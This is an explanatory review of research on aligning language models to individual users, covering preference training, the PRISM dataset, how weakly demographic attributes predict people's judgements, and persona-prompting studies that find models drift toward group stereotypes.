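# Aligning Language Models to Individual Users: Testbeds, Methods and the Limits of Demographic Personas

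## What it means to align a model to one person

A large language model first learns from text to continue a passage. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it, and this later training is a large part of what they call alignment. They usually collect preferences from many people and train one model on all of them, with no information about who expressed which. The result is a pooled model. Personalised alignment is the narrower task of adapting a model's answers to one user's preferences.

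*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for aligning models to individuals, partly because models trained on pooled feedback already favour some people's preferences. Developers typically relied on fewer than a hundred paid raters, mostly in the United States, and roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for one well-known dataset. The paper called this a "tyranny of the crowdworker". It also separated three things that a model might adapt to: a person's values, their taste in style (length, formality, how technical the answer is), and facts about them that the model retains.

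### How preference training works

The raw material is the preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one a user preferred. From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, a model that scores an answer by how much a person will probably like it. To get from scores to choices they mostly use the Bradley-Terry formula. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly simplified, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

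P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the reward score. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. This penalty, whose strength is written β, is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text fairly similar to its training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It is designed to reach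 the same optimum, because the shift in the model's probabilities from its starting point can serve as the reward score.

### What happens to the other 30%

Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A, 30% prefer answer B, and each user always makes the same choice. A reward model trained on all users' choices will learn to score A above B by the gap that reproduces a 70% win rate, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

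The next stage of training turns this mild lean towards A into something close to a rule. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that the best model under the penalised objective produces each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times the population's preference for it raised to the power 1/β. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If β is 0.1 and the starting model produces A and B equally often, the odds of A become (0.7/0.3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1, so the trained model gives A 99.98% of the time. (With an 80/20 split, the paper's own example, the figure is 99.9999%.) Everyone therefore gets A almost every time, including the 30% of users who prefer B.

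Slocum and colleagues propose a change to the penalty that lets the model's answers match the population's proportions. This is a good way to represent a range of opinion, but it does little for the person asking. If 70% of users prefer A and the rest prefer B, a model that randomly answers in those proportions gives a user the preferred answer 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than the 70% it would get by always answering A. To do better than 70%, the model needs some information about who is asking.

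Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context" because the rater's identity affects the choice but is not given to the reward model. They proved that pooled training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often, on average, it beats the alternatives, regardless of how strongly people prefer it. In their hypothetical example, a college admissions assistant has mostly high-income users, who prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The trained assistant mentions the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a lot.

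The data in the 70/30 example could also come from a population in which every person picks A seven times out of ten, perhaps because the two answers are nearly equally good. The reward gap would again be 0.85, but there would be nothing to personalise. Pooled data cannot distinguish these two populations without repeated choices linked to each person by a name or number, which is why so much of the research depends on a few datasets that record which person gave each response.

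### Whose preferences, and how to learn them

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as a function of the prompt, the answer and the user. Leaving the user out gives the ordinary population target. Replacing the user with a category, such as "retired Americans", gives a group target. Keeping the user gives the individual target, which is the hardest because one person rarely provides enough feedback to learn from. Xie and colleagues regard groups partly as a way around this shortage. Grouping users helps only if people in the same group want roughly the same answers.

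Developers can draw on four kinds of information about a user. The easiest to obtain is attributes such as age, religion and occupation, which together make up a demographic persona. The others are wishes the user states outright ("keep it short, don't flatter me"), choices between answers, and written history, meaning the person's past messages, posts or reviews. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) classes attributes as implicit signals, which reflect a person's judgement of a particular answer only vaguely. This seems right to me as a default for newcomers to the field, since a stated wish, unlike an age, is at least about answers.

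Research on aligning a model to one person began with personal attributes, because opinion polls already recorded them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. It found mismatches that persisted even after steering a model towards a particular group. However, polls have fixed answer options, and a group's average answers may not match those of any one member. In 2024 researchers released testbeds aimed at individuals. PERSONA builds simulated users from attributes, *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) builds them from reward models, and PRISM uses real people.

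### The PRISM dataset

Many later studies reuse PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries and collected the data in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey about their demographics and experience with language models. They also described in their own words how an AI model should behave and what they value in life, and scored how important they found qualities such as factual accuracy or creativity.

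Participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 different models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person to hold six conversations, two on any subject, two on something touching their values, and two on something controversial in their community. The participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. Afterwards, participants explained what they had liked and what was missing.

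The data show the limits of using one model for everyone. In the US sample, even the model that people chose most often had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the answers on screen. Some of that disagreement surely reflects different prompts, but Kirk and colleagues also found clusters of nearly identical prompts, including one asking whether God exists, where people still rated differently. They also found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important in the survey and the ones they credited when judging real answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses the same dataset to study this relationship.

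PRISM's sample leans White, Western and educated. The models were told to keep answers within 50 words, so the data can't show much about who prefers long ones. Its 68,371 ratings average about 46 per person, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, consider too few to model individuals well. Researchers keep using PRISM despite these limits because they lack an alternative. According to *PEARL* (2026), it is still the only public dataset in which the same user scores several answers to one prompt on a numerical scale and also completes a preference survey. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, is far larger but does not give voters a lasting identity.

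### Predicting a preference is not the same as writing to it

Most studies report held-out accuracy, the share of a user's choices left out of training that a model predicts correctly. But users want good answers from an assistant, and turning accurate predictions into good answers takes a further step.

Training a separate language model for every user costs too much, so a practical system would use a personal reward model to guide the writing token by token. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) finds that a reward model's accuracy at ranking two finished answers poorly predicts how well it does this. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the answers they help a small language model produce, and finds that the two rankings correlate. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because in one of its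 two tests the reward model picks the best of several finished answers, which is nearly the same task as ranking pairs. The answers were also graded by a language model, not by the users themselves.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a statistical model of taste to about 115,000 Arena votes and used it to simulate how often a tailored answer would beat the answer of the single best model in their sample. Choosing among ten finished answers with full knowledge of the user's tastes won 65% of the time, against 54% with knowledge of the prompt alone. Choosing a model before any answers were written, with tastes learned from 40 past choices, won only 53% of the time, partly because the same model's answers to the same prompt vary a good deal between attempts. Describing the user's tastes in the prompt won 68% of the time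 on a subset of 100 prompts. These are all predictions from the fitted model, and no real user judged the tailored answers.

Describing the user in the prompt is also roughly what companies do now. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed systems typically personalise by putting information about the user in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. When the chat history setting is on, ChatGPT may add relevant information from earlier conversations to new ones. Users can also adjust its warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and use of emoji in settings. ChatGPT therefore relies heavily on stated wishes and written history, while much of the research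 uses people's choices between answers.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory is improving. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's figure for "preference adherence" as 71.3% in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025. Following a stored preference is useful, but it doesn't establish that the person likes the answer better.

### How to tell whether personalisation is real

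A user may prefer a model trained on their choices to the original only because the training made it better for everybody. The fair comparison is with a pooled model trained on the same data. Kirk and colleagues made this comparison in PRISM-X, an experiment with returning PRISM participants. They trained two versions of the same Llama model on the same preferences, one with a component specific to each user and one without.

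A second check, the other-user control, is to predict one person's choices with a model fitted to someone else. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful example, using artificial users deliberately given conflicting tastes. In one run, a model fitted to the whole population predicted 52% of choices, barely above chance. A model fitted to the right user predicted 91%, and one fitted to a different, randomly chosen user predicted about 58%. If the last two figures had been equal, the supposedly personal part of the model would have captured nothing specific to the user, perhaps only a preference that almost everyone shares, such as a liking for clear answers.

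Another consideration is the person's self-consistency, or how far their own judgements agree with each other. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the favourite implied by their ratings matched the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time. A program that identified people's favourites 65% of the time would therefore be close to the best we could expect.

Dong and colleagues combine two of these checks to measure the room for personalisation, which is the gap between a pooled model's performance and how consistent people are. This gap can be small. In one dataset of summary ratings, the majority's choice already agreed with each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues guess that people are at most about 90% consistent, which would leave only a few points to gain. They took this rough ceiling from reliability standards for surveys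 and did not measure it. Simulated users are usually perfectly consistent by construction, so a method tested on them has more room to improve than it would with real people.

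## What surveys and annotations show about demographic attributes

Personalising a model from demographic attributes assumes that a person's age, race or occupation helps predict how they will judge an answer. Researchers have tested this assumption on opinion polls and on annotation datasets, in which many people rate the same texts for qualities such as offensiveness or politeness. Both often show that groups differ on average, but even real differences may not help predict what one member of a group wants.

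### Two groups that differ and want the same answer

Suppose the users in the earlier example, 70% of whom prefer answer A, fall into two equal groups. In the first group 80% prefer A, and in the second 60% do. A survey of a few hundred people would easily detect this gap, but the best guess for a member of either group is still A. That guess is right 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, so its overall accuracy is 70%, the same as that of a pooled model that always chooses A.

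Training a separate model for each group would change little. With the same settings as before, the first group's model would answer A more than 99.99% of the time and the second group's 98.3%.

Researchers often measure how much attributes reveal by explained variance (R²), the share of the variation in people's responses that their attributes account for. Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups, and 80% of one and 60% of the other prefer A to B. If we score a preference for A as 1 and a preference for B as 0, the variance across the whole population is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Within the two groups it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 0.20 on average. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 out of 0.21, a little under 5%.

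Attributes improve a guess between two answers only if the groups' majorities prefer different answers. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A, the same 20-point gap but now centered on an even split. The explained variance is 4%, slightly lower than before, yet knowing the group raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. So a low R² doesn't prove that attributes are useless, and they are most likely to help on questions that divide the population evenly.

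### Poll answers from people with the same profile

Much of the polling evidence comes from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built to compare language models with American demographic groups. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, and each poll typically has thousands of respondents. For every question, they calculated the share of each group that chose each option. They then compared a group's shares with a model's by how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other, so that "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". This measures how closely a model's answers resemble a group's, but ignores how much the group's members agree with each other. The polls also record each respondent's answers and attributes, so other researchers can use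 them to study individuals.

*Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared the answers of pairs of respondents who matched on all their recorded demographics (region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income). It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The pairs scored around 0.4 to 0.5. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means the pair give the same answer 70% of the time. Some of this agreement probably has little to do with shared demographics, because most people answer some questions the same way whatever their background.

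Hwang and colleagues also found that around 80% of pairs of people with similar opinions had different political ideologies. But only about 16% of all pairs shared an ideology, so ideology is more closely related to opinion than the 80% figure suggests. Among like-minded pairs, 40% shared an ideology in the poll on political views, well above the base rate, and 19% did in the poll on guns.

They then asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, to predict the answers of 100 respondents per topic. With no information about the respondent, it picked the right option 43% of the time. A profile of the respondent's demographics and ideology raised this to 47%. Using the respondent's eight most relevant past answers instead gave 52%, and combining them with the profile gave 54%. The profile therefore added four percentage points by itself and two on top of past answers.

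The averages hide large differences between topics:

| Topic | No information | Demographics and ideology | Both, plus eight past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | 41% | 51% | 52% |
| Guns | 40% | 51% | 63% |
| Economic inequality | 38% | 47% | 55% |
| Gender and leadership | 50% | 45% | 59% |
| America in 2050 | 43% | 41% | 46% |

On political views the profile did nearly all the work. On gender and leadership it made the predictions worse.

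This comparison favors past answers because they came from the same poll topic as the question. For example, someone's opinion of gun shows is a good clue to their opinion of gun safety courses. The model may also have made poor use of whatever information the profile contains. A statistical model fitted directly to people's responses can show how much information the profile contains.

### How much of the variation attributes explain

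Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted such a model to ten annotation datasets. They used a mixed-effects linear regression, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + effect of the rater's attributes + effect of the text + remainder

The text term gives each text its own baseline, so that the regression doesn't attribute to the raters differences that arise because some tweets are nastier than others. The marginal R² is the share of the total variance that comes from the attribute term. Hu and Collier define attributes broadly. Some of the datasets record attitudes, such as whether the rater considers toxic posts a problem, and one also records behaviour, such as which kinds of website the rater uses.

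| What people judged | Recorded about them | Explained by the person's attributes | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of posts on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24% | 65% |
| Social acceptability (crowdworkers) | Demographics | 9.7% | 34% | 57% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 20% | 71% |
| Toxicity of tweets (crowdworkers) | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 57% | 39% |
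| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 29% | 67% |
| Social bias | Demographics | 3.1% | 73% | 24% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 29% | 68% |
| Toxicity of tweets (volunteers) | Demographics | 1.7% | 42% | 57% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 44% | 55% |
| Social acceptability (volunteers) | Demographics | 0.5% | 51% | 49% |
| *Vote in the 2012 US presidential election* | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | n/a | 28% |

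In nine of the ten annotation datasets, demographic attributes explain between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance, and in the tenth only 0.5%. The highest figure comes from the dataset with the most detailed profiles, which include political affiliation, the importance of religion and LGBTQ status. Removing race, the most informative attribute in that dataset, lowers R² by only 2.4 percentage points.

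Demographic attributes explain much less of the variation than they leave unexplained. Hu and Collier suggest that the unexplained part reflects personality, moral and political beliefs, and life experiences that the datasets don't record. Some of it must also come from people answering inconsistently, which no amount of information about them would predict.

Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it assumes linear effects and ignores combinations of attributes. For personalisation, a more important limitation seems to be that it can't detect when a group objects to a particular kind of text. It can detect that one group rates texts higher overall than another, but a user who scores every answer a point higher than average still prefers the same answer as everyone else. To predict choices, we need to know how attributes interact with an answer's content, and this regression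 leaves those interactions in the unexplained variance.

### Why the election is different

The 71.9% for the presidential vote comes from 2,728 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Hu and Collier suggest that polarisation has made American voting more predictable. But the profiles in this survey included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, and there is good evidence that demographics alone would have predicted the vote far less accurately.

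Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used the same survey series from 1952 to 2020. For each election, they fitted models to 80% of the respondents and predicted the votes of the rest. Models using age, gender, race, education and income correctly predicted 63.9% of votes between the two main parties, averaged over the elections. Always guessing the more popular candidate would get somewhat over half right. Models using a wider set of attributes, including religion, church attendance, marital status and home ownership, reached 67.4%. Accuracy from demographics had not risen over the decades, and in 2020 the best of these models got 34% of voters wrong.

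Kim and Zilinsky predicted votes much more accurately when they added party identification to demographics, and this accuracy grew over time. Once a model had a voter's party, further information such as positions on issues added little. *Out of One, Many* (2022) reports a similar pattern for the language model GPT-3, which could predict votes from either party or ideology but did better with party.

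Party affiliation is closer to a stated preference than to an attribute like age, because someone who tells a pollster they are a Republican has nearly said how they will vote. It is most useful for predicting answers to questions about the parties themselves. Hu and Collier ran regressions on 21 other ANES questions, using the same set of attributes for each. These attributes explained 66% of the variance in whether people approved of the president's handling of the economy, but only 24% for whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt and 22% for whether police should check the immigration status of suspects. The 22% is still twice the best result from the annotation datasets.

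### Attributes as a substitute for a name

A language model trained on people's ratings can learn interactions that Hu and Collier's regression leaves out, for example that older readers object to swearing but not to bluntness. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model on five combined datasets, which cover the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations. The datasets contain about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, along with each person's age, gender, race and education.

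Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text, a set-up that resembles a reward model. One version received only the text. The other three also received the rater's four demographic attributes, an arbitrary identification number for the rater, or both. The researchers ran each version 30 times with different random seeds to make small differences visible.

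They first tested the models on new texts rated by people who also appeared in the training data. Adding demographic attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks, but adding the identification number improved them much more. Adding attributes to the number made no substantial difference.

The second test used people who were not in the model's training data. An identification number can't help with these people, but attributes should if the model has learned how age or education relates to ratings. Adding attributes gave a negligible gain over the text-only version.

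To find out where the gain in the first test came from, Orlikowski and colleagues separated people with a unique combination of attributes from people with a common one. In the intimacy data, for instance, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, while only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high school education or less. Predictions improved most for people with unique profiles and did not improve consistently for those with common ones. The model had apparently used the unique profiles to identify individuals and learned each person's habits from their other ratings.

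Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly. This could explain why attributes work better for them in the first test, but it fits less well with the second, where attributes gave almost no benefit for new people.

A 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the reverse. Attributes improved predictions of individual ratings, while identification numbers made them less accurate than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that the datasets and the design of the models may be responsible, but nobody has fully explained it.

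The other result shows that identifying individual users doesn't always help much. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) predicted the verdicts of 13,000 Reddit users on whether the person describing a conflict was in the wrong. A model given user identification numbers was right 85.1% of the time. It was still right 84.3% of the time for users it had never seen, whose numbers were no help, so most of its accuracy must have come from other people's verdicts on the same conflict. On new conflicts its accuracy fell to 66.7%, below the roughly 71% it would get by always answering "not in the wrong". These users had given about 16 verdicts each on average. In four of Orlikowski and colleagues' five tasks, the average was between 41 and 50 ratings per person, which may partly explain why their identification numbers were more useful.

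### The case for using attributes

Unlike past ratings, demographic attributes are available from a new user's first message. The large gains from identification numbers come only after that person has rated enough answers, though some methods shorten this cold start by borrowing from other users' choices. In the meantime, a profile that adds four points of accuracy could be worth having.

Demographic attributes are also most informative where a wrong guess is likely to annoy people. American presidential elections are usually close to an even split, and most supporters of one party disagree with most supporters of the other, so knowing someone's party changes the best guess about their view of a president. The same may hold for texts about a particular group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which demographic effects seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own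 identity, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts. Averaging over thousands of ordinary tweets and emails would mostly hide such an effect.

Polls and annotation tasks, such as rating how polite an email is, leave out some uses of a profile. For example, whether a reader is a nurse would matter when choosing between two explanations of a drug's side effects, because occupation indicates what the reader already knows. None of these datasets measures this benefit.

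Group data is also needed for purposes other than predicting individuals. Santurkar and colleagues used it to show that all the models they tested poorly represented the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. A developer could not have found this without recording who belonged to which group.

To predict one person's opinions, however, a developer who can ask a new user for their age and income could also ask for their views on the subject itself. In Hwang and colleagues' test, three relevant past answers predicted 51% of a respondent's choices, against 47% for the full demographic and ideological profile. These were the three closest to each question from a pool of up to 16, so a real assistant would need either a slightly longer questionnaire or a good guess about what the user will ask.

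## Experiments that give the model a demographic profile

Orlikowski and colleagues trained models on thousands of real ratings to learn how age or education relates to judgement. In persona prompting, a developer instead writes the attributes into the prompt, and the language model uses what it learned in training to infer what, for example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia probably thinks about elections. This can fail because the attributes give too little information about the person, or because the model has learned a distorted picture of what such people think. Both failures produce answers that look typical of a group, so telling them apart takes some care.

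### Seven models and a thousand survey respondents

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested persona prompting on 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They gave seven language models 55 of the survey's multiple-choice questions, five from each of 11 subject areas, and compared the models' answers with the respondents'.

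The models answered under three conditions. In the no-profile condition, the prompt was the same for every respondent, so each model gave one set of answers for all 1,000. In the profile condition, the prompt listed the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the dialogue condition, the prompt instead contained a short conversation in which a simulated user mentioned the same attributes while asking for career or investment advice.

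Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating the model's 55 answers with each respondent's 55 answers and averaging the correlations over respondents. A score of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Much of this score reflects tendencies that people share, since people in general give some questions high numbers and others low ones. Some of it may also come from the length of the scales, since some questions run from 1 to 4 and others from 1 to 10. The single list produced by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 0.599, not far below the best result any model achieved with a profile (0.617).

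The homogenisation rate measures how far the answers drift towards the typical member of a group. The centre of a group, such as everyone in one age band, is the list of its members' median answers. A respondent counts as homogenised if the model's answers are closer to that centre than the respondent's own answers are:

distance(model, centre) < distance(person, centre)

The rate is the share of respondents for whom this is true, averaged over the six attributes. As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group, which gave a rate of about 50%.

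| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment dialogue | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
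| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Demographic profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models, and all five had a homogenisation rate above the human baseline. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose by 0.029, but for 80.8% of respondents, its answers were closer to the group centre than the respondent's own answers were.

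A model that gave everyone bland, middling answers would also have a high rate, regardless of the profile. To rule this out, Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, so that a supposed age band became a random mixture of ages, and recomputed the rate each time to see what rates arise by chance. For the five models that gained accuracy, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones on all six attributes, and GPT-5.1's was on average 5.4 standard deviations above the shuffled mean. These models' answers therefore depend on the particular groups named in the profile. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gains come from replacing individuals with group prototypes, which they call alignment by stereotyping.

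### What a good guess would score

Zhong and colleagues do not discuss one objection to this conclusion, which can be inferred from their definitions. A model that knows only someone's attributes and uses them as well as possible will also give answers near the group centre.

Suppose that a group answers 55 yes-or-no questions, that 70% of its members agree on each one, and that answers to different questions are unrelated. Three programs try to answer for one member:

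| The program gives | Questions right | Homogenisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| The group's majority answer every time | 70% | About 100% |
| The answers of another member, picked at random | 58% | A little under 50% |
| The person's own answers | 100% | 0% |

The rate counts how often a program's answers are closer to the centre than the person's own. A typical member departs from the majority on 16 or 17 questions, so the list of majority answers is closer to the centre than almost any member's own answers and scores about 100%. The person's own answers score 0% because they can't be closer to the centre than themselves. Answering with a stranger's opinions gives the 50% baseline. If a program knows only the person's group, moving from about 100% to 50% makes it less accurate.

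Real profiles combine six attributes, so the best guess is the average opinion of the people who share all six. Since attributes explain little of the variance in most opinions, that average is probably close to the averages of the larger groups these people belong to, at least compared with how much individuals differ.

The accuracy figures fit this reading. The five models that gained from a profile, which come from four developers, scored between 0.336 and 0.584 without one and between 0.605 and 0.617 with one. They may have converged because they learned the same stereotypes, but they would also converge if these six attributes could support no more than about that much accuracy. Scoring the group centres as though they were a model's answers would help to distinguish these explanations, but Zhong and colleagues report no such score. The permutation test can't distinguish them either,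 because a model that used age and education correctly would also pass.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares these possibilities more directly. It uses regression to predict the average human answer from the same 31 attributes that the language models received. The models' answers were closer to a transformed version of this average than to answers drawn from individual people. This is roughly what we would expect if the models were guessing from the attributes, although the transformation could include some exaggeration.

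### Moving away from the centre

Homogenisation fell in all seven models when dialogues replaced profiles. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation preserves individuality better than a list of labels. But GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each dialogue from the profile it replaced. In one example, the clerk in Serbia asks which short certificate would raise his pay fastest. That detail makes him sound like a particular person, but GPT-5 invented it, so it adds no information about the real respondent's survey answers.

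With the two kinds of dialogue, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.539 and 0.574, both below the 0.584 it achieved with no information about anyone. Its homogenisation rate of 32.4% means that for about two-thirds of respondents, its answers were at least as far from the group centre as the person's own. Its answers had moved away from the group centre but were no closer to the person's. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-72B, which stayed closest to the group centres, was the most accurate model in both kinds of dialogue.

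Zhong and colleagues also cut the career dialogues short to see when the change happens. GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five, although the first turn already contained 71% of the demographic keywords. They argue that individual detail gradually overrides the group prototype. This may correctly describe what the model responds to, but the detail was still fictional.

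They address the worry that GPT-5's own stereotypes distorted the result. They point out that the simulator wrote conversations, not survey answers, and that homogenisation fell in model families unrelated to GPT-5. They also repeated the comparison on 80 real conversations from PRISM, where answers again moved away from the group centres in all four models tested, clearly in three. For GPT-5.1, the average distance rose from 1.78 to 1.98. However, this check did not compare the models' answers with any given by the PRISM participants, so it can't show whether the answers suited those participants better.

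Another of the paper's measures, centroid pull, weakens the claim that dialogue reverses the effect. It is the average amount by which the model's answers are closer to the centre than the person's, rather than the share of people for whom they are closer. Centroid pull grew under dialogue in five of the seven models, though it shrank in GPT-5.1.

An experiment with GPT-5.1 shows how hard the homogenisation rate is to interpret. Zhong and colleagues added statements drawn from the respondent's real survey answers to the profile, such as that the user strongly values family. The rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements acted as further demographic clues, and they call the result preliminary. The extra information may also have improved the guesses and removed some random error that had been pushing answers away from the centre. They give no accuracy figure for this condition,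 which would help to decide between the two explanations.

Making simulated people more varied doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that under ordinary persona prompting, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in answers as it does among real Americans. Common remedies, such as more random sampling or an invented life story, weakened the excessive correlations between opinions mainly by adding noise. With these remedies, the simulated respondents' consistency over ten days fell to 33–59% of the human level on one family of models.

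The party figure could come from missing information as well as from exaggeration. Suppose party explains 10% of the variance in an opinion and the whole profile explains 20%. The best possible guesses from the profile would vary only by that 20%, so party would account for half of their variance. This is five times its share in the human answers, without any stereotyping. A test for stereotyping therefore has to be one that a model making good guesses from the profile would pass.

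### Where the model gets the group wrong

Zhong and colleagues rely most on Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell with a profile while 69.4% of respondents were homogenised. They argue that this rules out the pursuit of accuracy as the cause. The result does show that answers can move towards a centre without being good guesses. But this model passed the permutation test on only three of the six attributes, so much of its closeness may be to people in general. We also can't use one model's bad guesses to interpret the same homogenisation rate in a model that became more accurate.

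Their better evidence is a measure they call bias amplification, the distance between groups in the model's answers divided by the distance between the same groups in the human data. A model that gave each group its own typical answers would score about 1. Five of the seven models scored above 1 when given profiles. Llama-3.1-70B barely did, at 1.03, but three others scored about 1.4 and QwQ-32B 1.77. Missing information doesn't readily explain scores above 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.95, so although it homogenised 80.8% of respondents, it did not exaggerate the differences between groups overall.

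Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, made a similar comparison for individual groups. They used three of the rating tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined, and asked 23 open models to rate texts with and without a profile. They then compared how far a profile moved the model's average rating with how far the group's real ratings differ from everyone's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results for models with the later, preference-based kind of training included these:

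| Task and profile | Group's real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White | -0.018 | -0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian | -0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |

Women in this dataset rated the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the models predicted that women would find them more offensive. A model that only lacked information would not have changed its ratings when the profile described a woman.

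Without a profile, these models already matched White raters best. The shift of more than 0.052 for Black raters did not correct this, because naming the group in the prompt worsened the match between the models' offensiveness ratings and those of Black raters by 0.074 (on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). Over all three tasks, profiles improved the match for White raters and for men, and worsened it for Black and Asian raters and for women. The average change over groups was close to zero because these effects offset each other.

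Results differed for the 11 models without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Profiles improved 10 of them on average and helped every racial and gender group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that this training introduces the imbalance.

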